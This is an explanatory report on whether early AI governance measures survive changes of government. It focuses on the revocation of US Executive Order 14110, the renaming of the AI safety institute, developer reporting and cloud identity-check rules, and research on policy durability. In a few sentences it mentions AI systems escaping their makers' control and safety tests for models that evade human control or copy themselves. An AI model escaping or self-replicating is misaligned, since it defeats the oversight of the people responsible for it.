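# Do Early AI Governance Measures Survive a Change of Government?

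## What does it mean for an AI measure to survive a change of government?

Between 2019 and 2024, governments adopted their first measures aimed specifically at artificial intelligence, including presidential orders, government institutes that test AI models, reporting duties for developers, export controls on computer chips, and a few statutes. Many of the leaders who adopted them have since left office, so there is now some evidence about which kinds of measure last.

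President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions on AI to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. But the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established in November 2023 to assess the risks of AI models, still exists under its third name. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses it, now describes it on a page headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

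Durability here means how far a measure keeps its legal force, purpose and practical effect after the government that adopted it leaves office. A measure can keep one of these and lose the others, so it would be too simple to call the order a failure and the institute a success.

### Six instruments, from the easiest to undo

How easily a new government can undo a measure depends first on its legal form. The steps below are mainly from the United States, where most of the early measures originated.

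Either side can leave a voluntary agreement between a government and companies, and a new government can let one lapse without formally cancelling it by no longer asking about it. Under Biden, leading AI companies promised to share details of their models with the new institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. Trump obtained his own pact in September 2026. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from breaking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The Trump administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the pact is still working.

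An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It remains in force when the president who signed it leaves office. An order ends when a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it, or a president revokes it with a new order, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. A president can revoke an order immediately, without consulting the other branches. By custom, the White House budget office and the Attorney General's lawyers review a draft order first, but that custom rests on an order John F. Kennedy issued in 1962, and presidents have skipped the review without legal consequence.

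Presidents can therefore keep reversing one another's orders for decades. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Congress seldom intervenes. It can pass a law nullifying an order that rests on powers it delegated to the president, but a president who likes the order can veto that law. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders. Congress can also refuse to fund an order, and for years it barred spending on a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for in a 1943 order.

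Agencies below the president issue memoranda that tell officials how to carry out a policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, wrote two under Biden's AI order, one in March 2024 on how agencies should use AI and one in October 2024 on how they should buy it. The office that issued a memorandum can withdraw or rewrite it, generally without asking the public for comment. A memorandum is only slightly better protected than an order, because someone has to undo it separately. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not automatically revoke the two memoranda. Two days later, the law firm Wiley Rein, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), advised clients that the administration would probably revisit at least some of the guidance and that they should watch for announcements. Trump's order, in the Federal Register (2025), had already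 instructed two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate".

A formal regulation is much harder to remove. Agencies write regulations under authority delegated by Congress, and those regulations have the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule, take public comments and consider them before it issues a final rule. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) notes that these steps also apply when an agency amends or repeals a rule. The *Regulatory Process Summary* from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, published in 2025 as the second Trump administration began its deregulatory work, makes the same point.

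Judicial review is another reason a regulation is harder to undo than an order. The Supreme Court has held that courts cannot directly review the president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but opponents can sue an agency for skipping the required steps. An agency can, however, skip the comment stage if it has "good cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, it can also generally withdraw a final rule without public comment if the Federal Register, the government's official journal, has not yet published it. A regulation that an outgoing government finishes in its last week may therefore have little more protection than a memorandum.

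Only a legislature can repeal or amend a statute. In the United States that takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes the bill. Congress can give an executive order the same protection by writing its terms into law. It did so with several sanctions orders against Russia, and a president who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute.

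The government's new term for AI is a small example of how a president can change the language agencies use but not the wording of statutes. In late September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order covers non-statutory documents, and for now it defines the new term by the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports.

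Statutes are easier to repeal in parliamentary systems. In the United Kingdom and Canada, the government usually controls the elected chamber, so a new prime minister with a secure majority can repeal a predecessor's act if doing so seems worth the parliamentary time.

Treaties come last by convention because they are the hardest instrument to adopt. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. Treaties may not be the hardest instrument to leave, however, since many allow a party to withdraw by giving notice, and American presidents have done this without the Senate's consent. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress without settling who holds the power. A treaty does make a reversal more difficult diplomatically, and any statute a country passed to carry it out stays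 in force until the legislature repeals it.

### Four fates

A government that dislikes an inherited measure does not have to cancel it. Four terms cover what can happen.

- Revocation is the formal cancelling of a measure by the authority that can cancel it.
- Redirection means keeping a body or rule in existence while changing its purpose, priorities or name.
- Capacity loss is the loss of the staff, money or expertise needed to carry out a measure that remains formally in force.
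- Continuation means that the measure keeps its legal force, purpose and practical effect largely as they were.

These can overlap. The US testing institute has a new mission and a new name, and in November 2026 ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But some of its work continues. In late October, the company Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks in AI models, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as the first from Scale's partnership with the institute.

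A tally of revocations would miss all of this, because the institute would count as a survivor. It would also give major and minor revocations equal weight. According to a later White House order, Trump rescinded 78 presidential orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. They include Biden's AI order and an order on who takes charge of the Department of Agriculture when its leaders are absent.

Revocation can also come too late to change much. According to the Biden administration, agencies had met their goals under the AI order by the end of 2024, except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025. Revoking the order in January 2025 did not in itself reverse the finished work. Trump also left two of Biden's orders from that month off his list of revocations, one on data centres and other AI infrastructure and one on cybersecurity with a section on AI. Wiley Rein found both still intact two days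 into the new term.

Revoking an order sometimes strengthens the policy behind it. In 2015 Obama revoked his own order on energy use in the federal government and replaced it with a broader one on climate change. An order can also stay in force without achieving its aim. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which Obama's order alone was not enough to close.

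### The changes of government

Six political changes since 2021 put AI measures to the test.

| Date | Country | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2021 | United States | Joe Biden, a Democrat, succeeded Donald Trump, a Republican |
| 5 July 2024 | United Kingdom | Keir Starmer's Labour Party replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives after the election of 4 July |
| 20 January 2025 | United States | Trump succeeded Biden |
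| 14 March 2025 | Canada | Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, and won the election of 28 April |
| 4 June 2025 | South Korea | Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party took office after the election of 3 June, two months after the Constitutional Court removed the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol |
| 3 November 2026 | United States | Democrats won both chambers of Congress, while Trump remained president |

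Some changes of government are harder tests of a measure than others. Canada changed its prime minister but kept the same party in power, so a measure that lasted there faced an easier test than one that lasted from Biden to Trump. South Korea's change was the most abrupt, because it followed an impeachment and the new president took office without the usual transition period.

The American midterm elections changed only the legislature. By 3 December 2026, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, the largest majority either party has won since 1990 (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*). Republicans had won 173, and run-off elections on 12 December were to decide two seats in Louisiana. Democrats also have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Democrats clinch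 historic House majority of at least 259 seats*).

These majorities are large, but they fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate). Even with both Louisiana seats, Democrats would need 28 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to restore a cancelled AI measure by statute against Trump's wishes. They can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and bargain over budgets, but those powers are mostly relevant to redirection and capacity loss.

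It is uncertain how much the new Congress will do on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. It also cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. It suggests that the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

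### What a change of government cannot show

Governments also cut, loosen and rewrite their own measures, so a change that follows a handover may not have been caused by it. The second Trump administration, for example, has changed its own rules on chip exports. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, with an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad. If a new president had taken office between the two decisions, many observers would probably have attributed the second to the new government.

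Survival is also ambiguous, because a new government may keep a measure that it agrees with, that would take too much effort to repeal, or that nobody has got round to repealing yet. An inventory made in the first week of a term mostly records measures of the third kind. The technology also changes in the meantime. Trump sought his September 2026 pact with the companies after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and a different president might well have responded to the same reports with a new measure.

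The reasons officials give can help separate these causes, although they are not always the real ones. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the testing institute's first renaming, he complained that earlier policy had imposed "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. It is reasonable to attribute that change to the new government. The second renaming came in autumn 2026, after Trump's order on vocabulary, and replaced a name his own administration had chosen sixteen months earlier.

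## What does research on policy survival predict?

Political scientists have measured how long executive orders, statutes, federal programmes and agencies last, mostly in the United States. AI measures are still too few and too recent for similar statistics, but these findings are a useful guide. Most of the studies record whether a government formally ended a measure, so they track whether it kept its legal force better than whether it kept its purpose or practical effect.

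### Which executive orders do presidents revoke?

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to US executive orders from 1937 to 2013. This method estimates the chance that a president revokes an order in a given year if it has lasted until then. An order from 2012 that was still in force in 2013 counts as having survived one year, with its later fate unknown. A simple count of revocations would treat it as being as durable as an order from 1940 that was also still in force. The method can account for both fixed features of an order, such as the political conditions when a president signed it, and conditions that change, such as who is president.

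Party turnover is the most intuitive predictor. Presidents are more likely to revoke an order if they disagree with the president who signed it, and presidents from different parties usually disagree.

By contrast, orders that presidents sign under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, tend to last longer. Thrower argues that a president who faces a hostile Congress may moderate an order to avoid provoking it, which leaves a successor less to object to. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower also attributes the longer duration to the higher quality of orders made during conflict between the branches and the wider consensus behind them.

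The strength of the current Congress matters because revoking an order is itself a unilateral act, which a cohesive majority can punish more easily. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on orders that presidents amended or revoked between 1955 and 2013, reports that presidents alter fewer orders when Congress is opposed to them or internally cohesive, and when public disapproval of them is high. Both constraints are stronger for revocations than for amendments, which usually change less. *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* (Barber, Bolton and Thrower, 2019) makes a related argument about new orders, that an executive is freer to act alone when polarisation is high and majorities are thin, because the legislature then has more difficulty retaliating.

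According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents eventually changed half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013 in some way, and revoked 31 per cent. New presidents used to revoke relatively few in their first year. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's, and Trump eleven of Obama's in 2017. Trump's revocation list of 20 January 2025 had 78 entries, some of them memoranda. Revocation rates from earlier decades may therefore understate the risk to orders signed now.

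The evidence for these predictors is uneven. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts* (2024), rechecked Thrower's data and found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. Correcting these errors changed the main results little. But adding or removing control variables (other factors that a statistical model holds constant) could make the estimated effect of each main political variable positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The result for disagreement between presidents was the most robust, so party turnover is a more reliable predictor than either of the two that involve Congress.

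Mass revocations also distort the data. In 1986 Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, about 23 per cent of the revocations in Thrower's original dataset. His White House described the orders as obsolete or inactive. Cancelling them was mostly housekeeping, so it is weak evidence of how a president treats a rival's policies.

Divided government may also change which policies become executive orders. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism*, which covers 1946 to 2020, finds that presidents facing divided government are more likely to use memoranda and other less visible instruments. If they move their most contentious policies into those instruments, the remaining executive orders would last longer even if presidents had not moderated them.

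### When revoking an order changes little

Lowande and Poznansky extended the data to January 2021, which gave them nearly 6,500 orders. Their main contribution is to distinguish a policy from its outcome. A policy is an instruction about what the government should do, and an outcome is what happens as a result. A new president can cancel the instruction at any time but may be unable to reverse the outcome. For example, land the government has sold is hard to recover, and declassified information cannot become secret again.

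They call such outcomes immutable, in the sense that reversing them is impractical or much more costly than before. They put an order in this group if it did at least one of three things:

- released assets or people that the government could not recover
- physically moved or altered property
- designated assets or staff for a specific purpose

An order that only created a task force, delegated authority or asked for recommendations did not qualify, even if its recommendations later led to something permanent.

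Presidents never revoked about three-quarters of the orders. Leaving out ceremonial ones, such as those that create awards, they revoked 30 per cent of orders with mutable outcomes and 21 per cent of those with immutable outcomes. The average chance that an order would be revoked during the next full presidential term was 11 per cent. In a model that allowed for political conditions, orders with immutable outcomes were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked during that term. A next president from the opposing party raised the risk by about 4.5 points, and signing under unified government raised it by about 3.

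These political effects came mostly from orders with mutable outcomes. For other orders, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the effects were positive or negative. The difference between the two groups was statistically clear for divided government but not for party turnover. Lowande and Poznansky suggest that a new president may gain symbolically from cancelling an opponent's order even if the cancellation changes nothing.

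Lowande and Poznansky studied one example, a federal programme that has given police forces more than $7.4 billion worth of surplus military equipment since 1997. After police in Ferguson, Missouri, drew national attention for using such equipment in 2014, Obama signed an order in 2015 that recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some camouflage clothing. Police forces gave up the recalled items within six months. The Defense Department had little use for them and storage was expensive, so it scrapped most of them. Trump revoked Obama's order in full in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that this had no practical effect on the distribution of equipment.

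Their classification is limited because it relies on the wording of orders and assumes that agencies complied. A program classified 63 per cent of the orders by searching their titles for set phrases, and the authors classified the rest by hand. They agreed with each other on 88.5 per cent of a test sample of 200.

Presidents also sign different kinds of orders than they used to. Until the early 1950s, most orders directly affected government assets or staff, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has. Modern presidents more often use orders to start a process or change how the executive branch manages itself, and a successor can stop that work more easily.

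### When a policy creates its own defenders

A policy can also last because it changes who has power. Policy feedback is the process by which a policy creates supporters, opponents or habits that affect whether it survives. Suppose a president opens an area of seabed to oil drilling. The companies that invest there have a reason to fight any later ban, and beachfront owners may organise to demand one. Both reactions are policy feedback. The oil already extracted is an immutable outcome, because a later ban cannot reverse the extraction.

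Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* (2024) uses a formal model to explain why feedback can protect an order that a new president could legally cancel. In the two-stage model, one interest group wants to change a policy and another wants to prevent the change.

1. The president favours the change and Congress opposes it. Each group spends its resources on moving both of them towards its own position. If Congress declines to pass a law, the president can act alone, but can move policy only a limited distance.
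2. A new president and Congress, both opposed to the change, take office. The groups compete again, with resources that now depend partly on the policy from the first stage.

A group's resources are B = α + βF(x), where α is the group's initial strength, x is the policy already in place, F(x) measures how far that policy favours the group, and β is the strength of the feedback. A large β means that a policy makes the groups it favours much stronger and weakens their opponents, while a β of zero means that it has no effect on their resources.

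In the model, a group with a high α can push even a reluctant Congress to legislate, and its law always persists because the group is still strong when the new government takes office. A weaker group has to settle for unilateral action by the president, which persists if β is large enough but not if β is zero.

In Foster's illustrative example, a weaker group needs more feedback for its policy to persist. The group opposing the change has a strength of 2, and its rival needs a strength above 3.5 to obtain a law. A rival with a strength of 3 gets only an executive order, which persists if feedback (β) is above 0.5. If the rival's strength is 2, β must be above 1.5. Foster counts a policy as persisting only if it moves further in the rival's favour during the second stage, so an order that simply isn't revoked would not qualify.

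Foster's real-world example is cannabis enforcement. Under Obama, the Justice Department issued memoranda telling federal prosecutors not to spend resources on enforcing drug laws against cannabis businesses that were legal under state law. Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who was well known for opposing legalisation, rescinded the memoranda in January 2018. Two years later there was still no evident return to enforcement, which Foster attributes to the political strength the industry had gained in the meantime. By contrast, the "Mexico City policy", which bars US funding for foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, is reinstated by Republican presidents and rescinded by Democratic ones. Neither side has gained enough from its periods of control over the policy to stop the other from reversing it.

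Foster's model also makes it harder to tell whether legal form explains why statutes outlast orders. If strong groups get statutes and weak groups get orders, statutes will last longer on average even if the two are equally easy to repeal. Foster accepts that legislation may also be harder to reverse for legal reasons. But a long-lived AI statute would not by itself prove that its legal form protected it, because the coalition that won the statute might have protected an order too.

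This argument rests on a theoretical model and one case, without a statistical test of feedback across many orders. Most of Foster's results hold when the assumptions change, such as when politicians can plan for the next stage. But the guarantee for statutes does not always hold, because a later government may also reverse a statute if the policy provokes a backlash that weakens its supporters.

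### Statutes, programmes and agencies

Studies of other instruments also find that political change affects survival, although a statute is formally harder to repeal than an order. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, examines how long major US laws last before Congress amends them. Maltzman and Shipan argue that complex laws are more likely to change because legislators are less certain of their effects at the outset, and that divisive laws are also more likely to change because a future majority can more easily reopen them. AI statutes are likely to be complex, and their effects are hard to foresee, so this research predicts frequent amendment even without a change of government.

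In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed US domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that changes in the party composition of Congress strongly affected programmes' survival and size. Size matters because a legislature can shrink a programme without amending the statute that created it.

Agencies are less permanent than commonly thought. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that about 62 per cent of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997, and identified political turnover as a main cause. A new AI institute therefore faces a real risk of abolition when its opponents take office. Renaming and redirection are harder to count than abolition, because an analyst has to decide whether the result is still the same agency.

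In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied what happens to major reforms after legislatures pass them. Congress removed many tax breaks in 1986 but later added new ones, eroding the reform without repealing it. Airline deregulation lasted much better, partly because airlines reorganised their routes and businesses around it. His cases fit Foster's account of feedback and suggest that, to last, an AI statute needs people who have adapted to it and would lose something without it.

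### Executive Order 14110 as a test case

Biden signed his AI order in October 2023 under divided government, when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House. Thrower's findings suggest this would favour the order's survival. But Trump, the next president, came from the other party, which controlled both chambers of Congress when he took office. He therefore had a strong reason to revoke the order and little reason to fear retaliation.

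The order mostly told agencies to write guidance, prepare reports and continue supervising AI. Under Lowande and Poznansky's rules, such an order has mutable outcomes, even though agencies had finished much of the work and published some of it. Its remaining duties needed continuing effort, which a new president could stop.

The table combines these conditions using the coefficients from Lowande and Poznansky's model without control variables. It shows the chance of revocation during the next presidential term if the next president's party also controls Congress.

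| Government at signing | Next president | Outcomes | Chance of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Same party | Mutable | 8% |
| Divided | Same party | Mutable | 13% |
| Unified | Opposing party | Mutable | 28% |
| Divided | Opposing party | Mutable | 20% |
| Divided | Opposing party | Immutable | 10% |

The Biden order fits the fourth row. Its risk was well above the average of 11 per cent, but the model would still have given it about an 80 per cent chance of lasting through Trump's term. It lasted less than a day into that term. One case cannot prove the estimate wrong, but there are reasons to think it was too high. The average covers thousands of routine orders that a new president has no reason to look at, while Biden's order was long, prominent and closely associated with him. The estimate is also less precise than the large number of orders makes it look, because it depends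 on a handful of handovers since 1937.

Foster's model fits the circumstances more closely because it covers a president who acts alone against a reluctant Congress and is succeeded by an opposed president and Congress. It predicts reversal unless the order has considerably strengthened its supporters. Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months, which left little time for anyone to build a business or an organisation around it. More time might have helped, although the cannabis case suggests that feedback would have been more likely to preserve the practices than to preserve the order itself.

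From January 2027, Trump will face a Congress with opposing majorities in both chambers. The findings in *Between Two Fires* suggest that he will then alter fewer of the orders he inherited. This prediction is weak because the paper's results on Congress are not robust.

### What a comparison of AI instruments adds

Direct research on the durability of AI measures is scarce. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how North Carolina governs its own use of AI, includes a short comparison. The paper distinguishes visibility from recourse. A government has visibility if it knows which AI systems it runs and who is responsible for them. People have recourse if they can learn that AI influenced a decision about them, challenge the decision and have it corrected.

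The authors conclude that executive measures for visibility came quickly and lasted across administrations. Executive measures for recourse also came quickly but were easy to revoke, while statutory recourse came slowly but was durable.

A December 2020 order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and that requirement is still in place. A March 2024 memorandum added requirements to notify people, let them opt out, provide human review and allow appeals. Its April 2025 replacement dropped notice and opt-out but kept appeals and human oversight. Gaikwad and colleagues explain a similar pattern in North Carolina partly by cost. An inventory fits into an existing office and its reporting routine, while a complaints process with authority needs new staff and a legal basis.

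The study compares durability in only three jurisdictions: the US federal government, the European Union and Canada. The comparison takes up one paragraph and is separate from the main evidence, 49 documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. Only the American case shows a new government withdrawing recourse, and even there some of it remained. Canada's protections are vulnerable because they are in a directive that the executive can amend, but this doesn't show that a new government has removed them. Canada's proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025 before it became law, so it is evidence that legislation is slow, but it can't show whether enacted laws last.

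The European evidence that statutes last is also thin. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has since postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. Those duties are still law, but people cannot yet rely on them.

North Carolina's rules offer recourse that would be easy to withdraw. The state tells its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but it does so through an executive policy that expressly gives no one a right to enforce it.

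## What did revoking Executive Order 14110 end?

Some instructions in Biden's AI order called for a single report by a fixed date. Others directed an agency to keep collecting information from companies, or to propose regulations that would bind companies later. The practical effect of cancelling each instruction depended on how far the agency had got and whether it had its own legal power to continue.

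### How Trump cancelled it

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening section justifies the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but it does not mention AI or give a reason specific to revoking the AI order.

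Trump wrote to the Speaker because Executive Order 14110 had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious hacking from abroad. He reported the change under two emergency statutes and added that the emergency remained in effect. Part of the legal basis for Biden's rules on cloud computing therefore outlasted Executive Order 14110.

Executive Order 14148 also left departments' statutory authority intact, so an agency that had acted under that authority could continue until told to stop.

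Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI, followed on 23 January 2025. The revocation had already taken place, and the new order's text in the Federal Register refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". In it, Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser to review every policy, directive, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. He also asked for a new action plan on AI.

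The clearest published change came in April 2025, when OMB replaced its memorandum on how agencies use AI. The review's other effects are easier to trace through each agency's later actions than through any general list of findings.

### Reports from the developers of very large models

Biden's most direct demand on AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president prepare American industry to support national defence. The act lets the president require companies to supply information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start using that power on AI developers.

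The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack
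- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how they secured them
- the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself

Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Biden set provisional thresholds, which Commerce could change. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster qualified if it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, although real runs are slower.

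On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent. The text in the Federal Register (2024) describes how the process would have worked.

1. Every quarter, a company would notify Commerce by email of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months.
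2. Commerce would send the company detailed questions, which it would have to answer within 30 days.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The general threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. Commerce expected the reporting to take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

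Commerce's proposal differed slightly from Biden's provisional rules. Commerce raised the networking speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

Commerce did not finish the rule before the handover, which came just over three months after public comments closed on 11 October 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from November 2024.

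Under the new administration, Commerce's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still placed the rule in the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The same agenda included an entry for rescinding Biden's framework on exports of AI chips, so Commerce was also using it to announce reversals. But the rule's listing is weak evidence that officials intended to finish it, because an entry can stay on an agenda just because nobody has removed it.

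Revoking the order ended the president's instruction that Commerce keep asking companies for information and keep the thresholds up to date. That is less than the phrase "reporting requirement" suggests, because companies had answered only one survey and the quarterly reports had not begun. The government kept what it had learned from the survey, although information about AI training goes out of date quickly.

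Commerce kept its authority to gather information because it held that authority under an earlier order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which Trump did not include in his list of revocations. In principle, Commerce could have sent AI companies another mandatory survey the day after the revocation. The authority also depends on Congress, which has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically.

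A final regulation would have been harder to repeal, but it would not have guaranteed much information. The proposed rule required companies to describe their safety tests only in reply to questions from Commerce. Commerce could have stopped sending questions, and companies would then have had to send it little more than a short email each quarter.

### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

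A foreign developer can train a large model on computing power rented from an American cloud company. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on these foreign customers. The proposal combined instructions from two presidents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

Trump gave the first instructions on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Executive Order 13984 directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. The rules were meant to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names and moving to new ones when investigators came close. Commerce would also be able to restrict accounts linked to particular foreign persons or countries with a record of such abuse.

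Biden's 2023 order added two requirements. A cloud provider would have to report to Commerce whenever a foreign customer used its services to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until Commerce chose its own definition, the requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of the size covered by the developer reports.

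Biden also wanted to close a gap involving foreign resellers, which rent American computing power and sell it on. American providers would have to make sure these resellers checked their own customers' identities and kept records such as payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Providers would also have to cut off any reseller that failed to report large training runs.

None of these requirements took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule is also missing from Export Compliance Daily's highlights of Commerce's spring 2025 agenda, although those highlights may not have included every pending rule. They include an item on cloud computing, but it belongs to a separate series of rules on technology supply chain security.

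The revocation removed the presidential instructions behind only part of the proposal. Trump's 2021 order was not revoked, so Commerce still had an instruction to propose checks on direct customers. But the instructions on AI training and resellers ended, along with the section in which Biden delegated his emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary to carry them out. Commerce would probably need a new order to revive those requirements in the same form, but it could resume the developer survey under authority it already had.

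Work on the older half of the rule, the identity checks, was already slow before the revocation. Commerce first asked for public comments on the checks in September 2021 and received 21. Most commenters expected the rule to burden providers, and some doubted that it would work, because capable hackers would get around the checks. Commerce took more than two years to publish a full proposal, and the rule was still not final when Trump returned to office a year later.

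Opposition to the full proposal was strong. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses, users' privacy and national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued the proposed measures would be ineffective. Two successive presidents from different parties had backed identity checks, but four years later there was still no binding rule for a new government to keep or repeal.

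### Had agencies already finished the work?

The order set short deadlines, and the Biden administration claimed that agencies had met nearly all their goals by the end of 2024. If so, Trump mostly revoked instructions that agencies had already carried out.

Agencies had already finished much of the work the order required before it was revoked. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. It published the report in March 2024, and banks could still use its advice after the revocation. Commerce had 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download, and it published that report in July 2024. In the same month, NIST finished a companion to its AI risk framework that covers generative AI.

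The order also led to Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which he signed in October 2024. As with OMB's memoranda, revoking the order did not automatically revoke it. But Executive Order 14148 required the national security adviser to review all national security memoranda from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

Revoking the AI order could not remove one finished regulation, because the Department of Homeland Security had issued it under immigration law. Biden had told the department to continue an existing effort to modernise the H-1B visa, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, including AI specialists. The final rule took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before the handover. Commerce might have obtained similar protection for its two AI proposals if it had finished them in time.

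The argument that the work was done is much less convincing for duties that Biden meant to continue. Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis", and Commerce had to update the thresholds regularly. The agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors at least once a year. An agency that delivered its first assessment on the deadline of 28 January 2024 would have had to deliver the next by 28 January 2025, eight days after the revocation.

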